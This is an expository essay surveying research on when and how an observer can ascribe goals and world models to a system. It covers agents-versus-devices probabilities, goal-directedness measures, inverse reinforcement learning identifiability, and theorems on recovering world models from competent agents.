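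They say they have only made a start on bounded rationality, and choosing the limits is difficult. If an observer makes them so strict that only the system's own policy satisfies them, there is no other policy to compare it with, so the system is optimal for every teleo-environment. The bad chess program would then count as doing its best to win and also as doing its best to lose. To avoid this, the observer needs evidence about the limits that doesn't come from the behaviour she is trying to explain, such as how much memory the program has and how long it takes to examine a move.

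## When does ascribing a goal explain more than describing a mechanism?

One way to decide whether to ascribe a goal to a system is to check whether the goal predicts the system's behaviour better than a description without goals, allowing for how much each assumes. For example, an observer can always invent a goal that fits a lectern's behaviour, but "it stays put" is shorter and predicts just as much.

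### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. An observer describes a system as a *device* by specifying its response to each input, and as an *agent* by specifying a goal and working out the responses from it. Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system can be described in both ways, and they leave out the design stance.

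They apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is easier to describe with physics. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their game-playing computer is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that can pick a move without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far simpler description than one of the device, which would have to list a huge number of apparently arbitrary numerical weights.

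The observer doesn't need to know in advance which goal or which mechanism to try. She lists the possible goals, gives each a weight, and works out how probable the observed actions would be for an agent with that goal. She then multiplies each probability by the goal's weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is called a *mixture*, and she calculates another one for the possible devices. If she began by thinking that agents and devices were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

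probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* and *D* are the probabilities that the agent mixture and the device mixture assign to what the system did.

Suppose a system can move up, down, left or right on a grid, and the observer considers only four goals, each with weight 1/4: reaching a red, green, blue or magenta balloon. The system takes nine steps, and each is the single best step towards the red balloon. The observer allows for mistakes by giving the agent an error rate ε, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. An agent with error rate ε that is heading for the red balloon would take nine best steps in a row with probability (1 − ε)⁹, which averages 1/10 over all error rates. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 1/40, ignoring what the other three balloons contribute to *A*.

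A device on this grid responds only to its *context*, which consists of what is in the square ahead and which way it last moved. The observer starts with no idea what it will do in a given context, and she learns by watching. If all nine steps happen in one context and the system moves up every time, she gives the first step a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on until she gives the ninth 9/12. These multiply to 1/220, so the probability that the system is an agent is

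(1/40) / (1/40 + 1/220) ≈ 0.85

Suppose the nine steps fall into three contexts, with three steps in each. The observer has to learn what the device does in each context from scratch, so each context contributes 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20, and *D* is (1/20)³, or 1/8000. The probability of an agent rises to about 0.995, because one goal explains the system's behaviour in all three contexts, while the device description needs a separate rule for each. Including the other balloons could only raise these figures. If every step had also been the single best one towards all of them, *A* would be 1/10 and the first result would be about 0.96 instead of 0.85.

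Even 0.85 seems too high for a system that did the same thing nine times. A ball rolling nine squares straight towards a balloon would get the same probability, and nobody thinks the ball wants the balloon. The probability is this high because the observer gave no special weight to continuing in the same direction. If she puts a tenth of the device weight on that rule, *D* rises to about 0.104 and the probability of an agent falls to about 0.19. The result therefore depends on which mechanisms she thought of, and someone who knows little physics will find agents in many places.

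Orseau and colleagues consider getting around this by including every mechanism that a computer program can express and giving shorter programs more weight. But one of those programs takes a goal and works out the best actions. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by including that program, which adds only a fixed amount of length to the description. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can ever become. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. That could favour the agent description too much, since the time it spends planning isn't penalised, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These are reasonable choices, but an observer who made different ones would get different probabilities.

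### What happened on the grid

In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and the four balloons, then calculated the probability of its path under each mixture. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 1 means the path was about 2.7 times as probable under one mixture as under the other.

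| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. A system that only reacted to the square in front of it would have been unlikely to get there.

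The wall-following result is less convincing. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but prefer the simple rule of turning when there is a wall ahead. But their list of goals contained only the four balloons, so the calculation never compared that rule with a goal of avoiding walls. If it had, the result might have been close, as it is for the thermostat.

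For the random path, the test gave a 92 percent probability that the triangle was a device, but this meant only that the device explanation fit better than the one alternative tested. An observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step would have scored 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

They also steered the triangle towards one balloon, turned it away before it got there, and took it to the green one. An agent with a single fixed goal described this path worse than a device did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). When they allowed the agent to change its goal, its score improved to 30.3. They made each change improbable, and more so the longer the triangle had been moving, because an observer who allowed goal changes freely could explain almost any path.

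### How much a goal improves prediction

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it is pursuing a particular goal she already has in mind. The paper represents the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes (called a utility function in the paper), so pursuing the goal means trying to get a high score.

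In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The reward function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The observer shouldn't assume that a mouse that wants cheese always gets it, so she considers every level of success. For each level, she takes the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way, so that she assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. Here that just means going towards the cheese with some fixed probability. The value that best predicts this mouse is 0.8. The measure then compares the average logarithm of the probabilities she gives to the mouse's moves with what she would have got by treating each move as a coin toss:

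(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two moves. A mouse that went each way half the time would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese is just as useful for predicting what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign in front of the score when a system does worse than chance.

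Multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the score unchanged, as it should, since the numbers in a reward function have no natural unit. But longer tasks allow higher scores because there are more moves to predict. For example, a system that makes ten choices between two moves can score up to 6.9. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself mean that a system pursues a goal more strongly.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can search through many reward functions and keep the one with the highest score, but she has to decide what those functions may reward. If they may reward the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that every deterministic policy is the best one for some invented goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using only reward functions that depend on other things, such as where the mouse ends up. They add that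 measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. The observer can also make the opposite mistake and leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, as when a burglar looks aimless to someone who records only what he buys. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, assess a policy without assuming a particular goal. They compare the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and choosing a nearly optimal policy for it with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. To test this, they trained a program to distinguish policies produced in these two ways across thousands of small random environments. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose actions that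 left the system where it was. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less. That pattern may hold for most randomly drawn goals, but it would count against a sentry, whose goal is to stay at his post.

### Absent cheese and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind is objective. Several of its objections are variations on the mouse example.

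In one example, there is no cheese on the grid. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as possible. They conclude that, unless the measure is qualified, any system counts as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. In another example, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse, and staying still is again as good as any other behaviour for getting cheese. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

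The measure depends on how much a goal helps predict behaviour, not only on whether the behaviour is optimal, so these cases are not serious problems for it. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may deal with the stone. They doubt that it covers the black hole, because the mouse's choices can lead to different situations that have the same value. But the proof relies on every policy earning the same reward, which is also true of the mouse near the black hole. Knowing that the mouse wants to be swallowed doesn't help an observer predict whether it will go left or right, so the score is zero.

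Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if every possible behaviour scores zero, then zero is also the maximum, and all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. They seem to misread what zero means. The score measures evidence, and when no behaviour could provide any, the observer should conclude nothing about whether the mouse wants cheese. Similarly, you can't tell which team a man supports from the result of a match he watched on television.

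The measure can miss a system's goal when the system acts on false beliefs. Suppose there is no cheese in the grid, and the mouse goes to each corner in turn, sniffs, and moves on. It looks very much like a mouse searching for food that it believes is there, but its score for obtaining cheese is still zero, because the calculation uses the actual effects of the mouse's actions. An observer could do the calculation for a grid with cheese hidden in one of the corners. Orseau and colleagues allow for this in their general theory, where the agent may have an imperfect model of its surroundings and learn as it goes. But the observer would then be choosing the mouse's beliefs as well as its goal, which makes it easier to find some combination that fits its behavior.

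Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice on the grid. If the mice are competing, one that moves away from the cheese may be bad at following a scent, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. Working out the best move for one mouse requires a model of the other, which may contain a model of the first. Methods exist for such cases, but the calculation grows very quickly with the number of possible decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can apply the measure to a busy market or a large group of AI systems, though it doesn't show that the members of such a group have no goals.

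### How finely to specify a goal

A mouse seeking cheese might want any cheese, this piece of cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop feeling hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer can distinguish pursuing a goal from pursuing the same goal with an added condition. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour, and a quick victory is consistent with both.

Giving the mouse a choice helps an observer decide how specific a goal to ascribe to it. Suppose she offers it cheddar and brie ten times, and it takes the cheddar every time. If it wanted cheese of any kind, it should have no preference, and the chance of ten cheddars would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it wanted cheddar in particular, ten cheddars would be practically certain. Even if she had initially considered the cheddar goal only an eighth as probable as the simpler one, it would now be 128 times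 as probable. But if she had offered only cheddar, both goals would have predicted the mouse's behavior equally well, and the simpler one would still be eight times as probable. A more specific goal is therefore the better explanation only if it improves her predictions enough to outweigh its lower initial probability.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to move through a grid to a goal square. Some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model nearly always reached the square, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of trials, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An observer who assumed that the model was trying to reach the goal square could have predicted most of what it did. If she had added that it was slightly drawn to keys, she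 could have predicted many of its mistakes too. In a grid with no key, she would have had no reason to add this.

Without a penalty for detail, the best-predicting goal can be more specific than the one a system was built to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues saw this in an experiment on a grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They calculated the best policy for reaching a goal region, then made the region larger. With one goal square, the policy scored 37.8 for its actual reward function. With four, it scored 18.9, because many different policies could now reach the goal, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the policy was aiming there. When they searched for the reward function that best predicted the four-square policy, the score rose to about 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward function that counted only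 those squares predicted it better than the one it was optimal for.

The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Suppose a woman is saving for a car, and her decisions this month affect whether she gets it only through her bank balance at the end of the month. She will score at least as high for the balance as for the car. This helps an observer who can't wait to see whether she gets the car, but the outcome with the highest score may be only a means. To find out whether she wants the money for its own sake, someone would have to offer her the car for free and see whether she kept saving.

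### Does a successful prediction show a real goal?

Under Dennett's early view, observers had no reason to ask whether a system really had a goal if ascribing that goal predicted its behavior well. Two recent papers about AI disagree on whether to ask this question and on what would count as an answer.

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if treating a system as an agent predicts and explains its behaviour well, this is evidence that the system really is an agent, especially if no other kind of explanation will do. This success is a sign of agency rather than what makes the system an agent, just as a driving licence is a good sign that somebody can drive but isn't what makes her able to. List compares this with physics, where the best evidence for gravity is that assuming it explains so much.

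Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, hold that taking the intentional stance implies nothing about what a system is really like. They think a claim that an AI system has real intentions needs independent support from theory and experiment. They point out that people easily see minds where there are none. Users credited the early chatbot ELIZA with understanding because of a few superficial cues in its replies, and people who watch a short film of moving triangles and circles describe chases, fear and escape.

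These examples show that an impression of agency is weak evidence, but List's argument doesn't rely on impressions. A user who thought that ELIZA cared about her would have wrongly expected it to ask the next week how her mother's operation had gone. The comparison with gravity also sets a high standard, because gravity does better than rival explanations. A goal such as the stone's wish to be low may predict well, but it doesn't meet that standard if a simple mechanism predicts just as well. List and Freire and colleagues could agree that using words such as "wants" proves nothing. They still disagree about whether a goal that does better than rival explanations has some of the support that Freire and colleagues ask for. If a goal is a disposition, it does, because such predictions test dispositions directly. This is much less clear if goals are inner states, as Fodor holds.

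List's position also differs from the test that Orseau and colleagues proposed, which treats "agent" and "device" as competing descriptions whose probabilities add up to one. List thinks that one system can have correct descriptions at several levels, so a complete account of an AI system's algorithm wouldn't show that it had no goals. An engineer with a copy of AlphaGo's weights could predict its moves exactly, but it would still be true that the program tends to win from a wide range of positions. The low probability of "agent" that the test gives the circling triangle is therefore best read as a reason to use the device description, rather than as proof that the agent description is false.

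Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on the observer's choices. The observer decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system.

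That objection is too quick, because a fact can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other. Nobody yet has a rule for converting judgements about agency between observers who make different choices, and Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of those choices to later work. They suggest that observers might prefer the choices that give the best predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard think that a score describes only how well a model fits a system, but they also accept that such scores can be useful in practice.

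A successful prediction can also reveal a goal without revealing whose it is. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon looked like an agent by 940 to 1, but Orseau and colleagues had chosen its moves, so the goal behind its path was theirs. Watching the triangle could not have shown this, but disconnecting the controls would have, because the triangle would have stopped.

List describes a test for whether a system's own state causes what it does. An intention makes the difference to an action if the action wouldn't have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. *Math for AI safety* mentions an AI agent that books the wrong flight, and whose operator asks what it was trying to do. Suppose he thinks it was looking for the cheapest fare. He can tell it that price doesn't matter and see whether it books a different flight, then ask for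 cheap tickets on other routes and see whether it finds them. If it books the same flight whatever he asks for, perhaps because the website fills in that flight by default, he was wrong that it was looking for the cheapest fare, even though that explanation fitted the original booking.

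## What does success across many environments reveal?

The operator of the flight-booking agent could learn more by varying his requests than by studying a single booking. Computer scientists have shown that, with enough variety, an observer can recover a system's goal almost completely, or find out what the system must have learned about its surroundings. But the observer needs to know a good deal about the system beforehand.

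### Three inferences

A system has a *world model* if it contains information from which someone could predict the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how planners and observers can work out any one of a system's policy, goal and world model from the other two.

| Known | Inferred | For the taxi driver |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Which way she will turn, given the street map and her destination |
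| Policy and world model | Goal | Where she is going, given her turns and the map |
| Policy and goal | World model | How the streets run, given her turns and her destination |

Inferring a goal from a policy and a known environment is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Richens and colleagues instead prove a result about inferring the world model. An observer who knows only the policy can't make either inference and has to ascribe a goal and beliefs together, as with teleo-environments.

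### Recovering a goal

Suppose a mouse in a maze can turn left to cheese or right to water, and it turns left. Any reward function that scores cheese above water fits this choice. The experimenter can't tell whether the mouse likes cheese slightly more than water or a hundred times as much, and she has learned nothing about how much it likes nuts, because there are none in the maze.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes ambiguity that a better experiment can remove from ambiguity that no experiment can. A mouse that valued everything equally would do equally well on any path, so however many mazes an experimenter builds, she can't rule out that the mouse is indifferent and keeps finding the cheese by chance. She also can't determine the scale or zero point of its rewards, because a mouse that scores four places 1, 2,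 3 and 4 makes the same choices in every maze as one that scores them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Neither ambiguity matters much for predicting a mouse that does care about something.

The ambiguity about cheese and nuts matters because two reward functions can lead to the same choice in one maze and different choices in the next. The experimenter can remove it by designing the next maze well. Suppose she scores cheese, the mouse's favourite, at 1 and an empty bowl at 0, and wants to find the value of nuts, which lies in between. One door leads to nuts. The other leads to cheese with probability *p*, and otherwise to the empty bowl. A mouse that maximises its expected reward will gamble whenever *p* is greater than the value of nuts. If it chooses the nuts when *p* is 1/2, they are worth at least 1/2, and she tries 3/4 next. Each trial halves the range, so after seven trials she knows the value to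 within 1/128.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose where each action leads, within a fixed set of places, can recover the whole reward function apart from its units. The number of environments she needs grows logarithmically with the precision she wants, as in the example, where one extra trial doubles the precision. Usually she must choose from a given set of environments, such as the terrains where she can ask someone to drive. Always picking the one that narrows the possibilities most is then close to the best plan. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar strategy to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Its method cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable first estimate, then selects the ones that most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

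The mouse in these examples always takes the best option. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions, so it tries every action sometimes and better actions more often. An observer can use these frequencies to work out how much better one action is than another, but only in total, combining what the agent gets now with what it expects later. If a mouse often runs down a tunnel with cheese at the end, it may want the cheese, or it may enjoy running down tunnels.

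We can measure this gap by counting the unknowns. In a maze of ten rooms with four moves in each, a reward function has 40 numbers, one for each move in each room. The mouse's policy supplies only 30, because the four probabilities in a room must add up to 1, leaving ten undetermined, one for each room. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any long-run value for being in each room, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy.

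A second maze, with the same rooms and moves but different connections, supplies another 30 numbers. Cao and colleagues show that if the two mazes differ in the right way, only one reward function fits both policies, apart from a constant added to every reward. The scale is now fixed because they assume the observer knows how strongly the mouse favours variety. The observer could move the cheese and see whether the mouse still runs down the tunnel. She could also compare mice that want the same things but differ in patience. Less patient mice should run less often if they are after the cheese, but patience should matter less if they enjoy the tunnel itself.

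A second maze that differs only in the colour of its walls would reveal nothing more about a system's goals. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if they differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an equivalent condition that is easy to check and that any successful pair must meet. It also describes cases where the observer can't identify the reward function but can still train an optimal agent for a new environment, which is just as good for prediction, because the same behaviour is optimal there under all the remaining candidates. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. They find that two sufficiently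 different environments can be enough to predict optimal behaviour in any other, while one may be enough if the new environment differs from it only slightly.

### What the observer has to assume

All of these methods assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards, or departs from the best choice in a way that the observer can describe. They also assume that she knows how each environment responds to the agent's actions. She may be able to learn this by watching for long enough, but it is harder to find out what the agent believes about the environment. Suppose nuts are worth 0.3 to the mouse, but it thinks the gamble pays off half as often as it really does. It will keep choosing nuts until *p* reaches 0.6, and she will conclude that nuts are worth 0.6. Adding more gambles won't correct the error if the mouse misjudges them all in the same way.

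The agent's goals must also stay the same across environments. A mouse that has just eaten cheese may prefer water in the next maze, and an experimenter who tried to explain both choices with one reward function would infer a nonsensical function or find none that fits.

An observer can also go wrong by recording rewards too coarsely. Suppose a lever gives cheese half the time and nothing the other half, and the experimenter has worked out that a press is worth 1/2 to the mouse on average. That average fits cheese being worth 1 and getting nothing being worth 0, but it also fits values of 0 and 1, or 10 and −9. If she fixes the lever so that it always gives cheese, a press will be worth 1, 0 or 10, depending on which of these is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the data can't distinguish reward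 functions that give an action the same average reward but divide it differently among the outcomes, the inferred reward for that action could be anything in a new environment where the chances of those outcomes are different. The experimenter could get the missing evidence by fixing the lever and watching what the mouse does, but she wanted to predict that behavior beforehand.

### Recovering a world model

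An observer who already knows the goal can ask what the system must have learned to achieve it. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70 percent of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure can learn it by giving the robot an either-or goal. The robot must either press a red button and then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes, or press a green button and then have it open more than *r* times. The robot has to press a button before it touches the door, so the observer can see at once which alternative it has chosen.

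| *r* | Chance of "at most *r*" (red) | Chance of "more than *r*" (green) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A robot that chooses well switches from green to red when *r* reaches 7. This is correct only if the door opens on between about 65 and 74 percent of pushes. The observer has therefore estimated that rate fairly closely without pushing the door or looking inside the robot, and she could narrow the range by asking about more pushes. A less reliable robot gives a wider range. If it only has to do half as well as the best possible robot, it may press the wrong button when *r* is 6 or 7, but not when *r* is 5 or 8, where the wrong choice is much worse.

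Richens and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that the agent can see its state and get from any state to any other, and that the agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. An agent has *failure rate* δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability *P*, the observer can work out *P* from the agent's policy with an error of at most

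√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Probability of the transition | Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agent with long enough goals can thus perform quite badly and still have to know a lot. With a failure rate of 0.9, it may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, but goals of depth 501 still require it to know a probability of 0.5 to within 0.10. The theorem guarantees less for rare events, because even a small error of 0.02 is twice the probability of an event that happens one time in a hundred. An agent could treat that event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

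The proof requires the agent to do well only at a small set of either-or goals like those about the door. Richens and colleagues also recovered fairly accurate models from trained agents that failed completely at some goals, although the theorem guarantees nothing for such agents.

The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also considered *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Suppose a robot can pull either of two levers and has to get a token on the next step. It needs to know which lever is more likely to give one, but it would pull the same lever whether the chances were 90 and 10 percent or 51 and 50. They prove that nobody can work out anything about the individual probabilities from an optimal myopic agent's policy. The frog's tongue reflex can likewise work well even if the frog hasn't learned how one snap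 affects its chances at the next.

The theorem is stricter than an older, more famous one. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to show that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, they proved only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy. A device that does the same thing in every situation also has a deterministic policy, and few people would say that it contains a model of anything.

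### Chance and hidden states

Two of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent never acts at random and that it observes its whole environment, exclude most real systems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both.

An agent that chooses at random may press both buttons, so the observer looks for the value of *r* at which it starts to favour red. This works only if the failure rate is below 1/2, because an agent that had to do only half as well as possible could toss a fair coin at every either-or goal, and its choices would carry no information about the door. The estimates are also less precise. For an even chance and goals of depth 51, the error can be up to 0.18 with a failure rate of zero and up to 0.28 with a failure rate of 0.4.

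Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between having the door open on all *r* pushes and having it stay shut on a single push. If the door opens 70 percent of the time, it has a 34 percent chance of opening three times in a row, a 24 percent chance of opening four times in a row, and a 30 percent chance of staying shut on a single push. So the robot prefers the openings when *r* is 3 and the single failure when *r* is 4. These two choices put the door's probability of opening between about 0.68 and 0.72.

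The extension to hidden states is surprising, as Cifuentes acknowledges. It covers even an agent that receives the same observation everywhere, and it is hard to see how such an agent could know its environment. Part of the explanation is that the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can detect them, so it could achieve a goal without ever finding out. The agent also doesn't have to navigate, because the goals have no deadline and an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to. It only has to make the right initial choice between the buttons, which depends on the door's probability. The result might fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, or if slow success counted for less.

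The theorem shows that if an agent chooses well on these goals, by whatever means, its choices reveal how often the door opens. It doesn't explain how an agent that can't detect the door could have learned this, which makes it less useful as a guide to how real agents learn.

### What the agent has learned, and what it believes

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains enough information to simulate its environment, but they don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. The robot might contain a map of the building, or an enormous table listing which button to press for each goal. An observer could extract the same probabilities from either, much as a visitor can find Cummins's house by following directions that don't include its location.

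Later work comes closer to describing what is inside the agent. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent that does well on average at a suitable range of betting tasks must have a memory that distinguishes situations with different prospects. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that must learn from experience what kind of environment they are in, so anything they know about it has to be in their memory. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions for recovering an environment's workings from an agent's internal estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A system could meet the conditions in all three papers without having beliefs in Fodor's sense.

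The observer can also use either-or goals to look for false beliefs. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, even if that model is inaccurate. The same procedure then recovers that model. If the robot wrongly thinks that the door opens on 30 percent of pushes, it will switch to red when *r* reaches 3, and the observer can infer the mistaken figure.

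This works only if the robot is pursuing the goal she set. Suppose it knows that the door opens 70 percent of the time but dislikes the red button enough to put off switching until *r* reaches 8. The observer will conclude that it overestimates how often the door opens, mistaking a desire for a belief, as an observer could with the robot and the shredder. Here she can test for the mistake by swapping the buttons. If the robot dislikes red, it will now switch too early, whereas a false belief about the door would leave the switching point unchanged.

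### Goals that come from outside

Each agent in these theorems takes its goal and the history so far as inputs, so it is defined by what it does when given a goal. Wide competence therefore shows what the agent must have learned, but not what it would pursue without being given one.

A taxi driver who can take any passenger to any address by a good route must know the streets, and her passengers could draw a fairly accurate map from her turns. But they couldn't tell from those turns where she goes on her day off. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to her working week would recover a list of other people's destinations. Similarly, the delivery drone in *Math for AI safety* could carry a bomb as well as a pizza.

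The more versatile a system is, the harder it is to infer its goal from what it can do. An observer guessing a woodpecker's goal from its abilities would have few candidates. But if a system can serve a thousand goals equally well, its abilities give her no reason to favor any one of them. If she already thought one of them likely because of who built the system or how, learning that it is good at all of them should not change her estimate.

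Competence limits how much an agent's own aims could interfere with its work. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on every goal can't sacrifice more than a tenth of its possible success to other aims. But it could still pursue those aims whenever two ways of achieving the assigned goal were equally good. If the taxi driver always chose the route past a certain bakery when two routes took the same time, an observer might learn something about her that her passengers' requests didn't explain. Her success rate wouldn't reveal this, because she would be equally successful on either route.

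### A new environment

Even an observer who knows the agent's goal, and has seen its actions and their results, may be unable to predict what it will do when its surroundings change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, and it always chooses the treatment it believes is best for that. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works in its hospital.

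Two in five patients have good blood pressure. Half of them recover with A, and all recover with B. Of the patients with poor blood pressure, a third recover whichever treatment they get. B therefore cures 60 percent of patients overall and A cures 40 percent, so the AI prescribes B.

The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The AI may not prescribe B to these patients, even though everyone with good blood pressure recovered on it. It may not believe that patients whose blood pressure is good only because of the second drug will respond like those whose blood pressure was good already. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit all the data from the hospital.

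| | Recover with A | Recover with B | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original hospital, on both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, on one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models disagree only about the patients who used to have poor blood pressure. In one model, once the drug has improved their blood pressure, two thirds of them recover with B and none with A. In the other, all of them recover with A and none with B. The original hospital's records can't be used to tell which model is right, because nobody there saw those patients with good blood pressure. The AI must have some opinion about this to choose, but an observer can't discover it from the AI's past choices.

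Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a choice in such cases. Loosely, the new circumstances must already have been common. Let *q* be the share of the hospital's patients with good blood pressure, and suppose it were larger while the recovery rates among those patients stayed the same. With the second drug, B must cure at least *q* of all patients, since it cured everyone whose blood pressure was already good. A fails half of those patients, so it can cure at most *q*/2 + (1 − *q*) of all patients, even if it cures everybody else. B is certain to be the better choice if *q* is above 2/3. In the example *q* is 0.4, so the AI might choose either.

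Watching the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities for the observer. If it had also learned how the treatments work in a hospital where everyone took the second drug, that would settle the question. Success across many environments requires more knowledge than success at many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues explain the difference using an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. For example, suppose a green lamp in the robot's building is lit whenever a door is unlocked. The robot can achieve every goal there without knowing whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp. If somebody began switching the lamp on by hand, the robot would need to know which controls the other.

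Vague information about a change can leave the observer without a prediction. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that its patients' blood pressure will differ somehow, the observer can't rule out any treatment, because she doesn't know what change the AI will assume. Even a fairly specific description may not be enough. In one of their examples, the AI moves to a hospital where the patients are older and 90 percent of them, instead of 40 percent, have a particular blood-pressure level. Their method still can't exclude either treatment.

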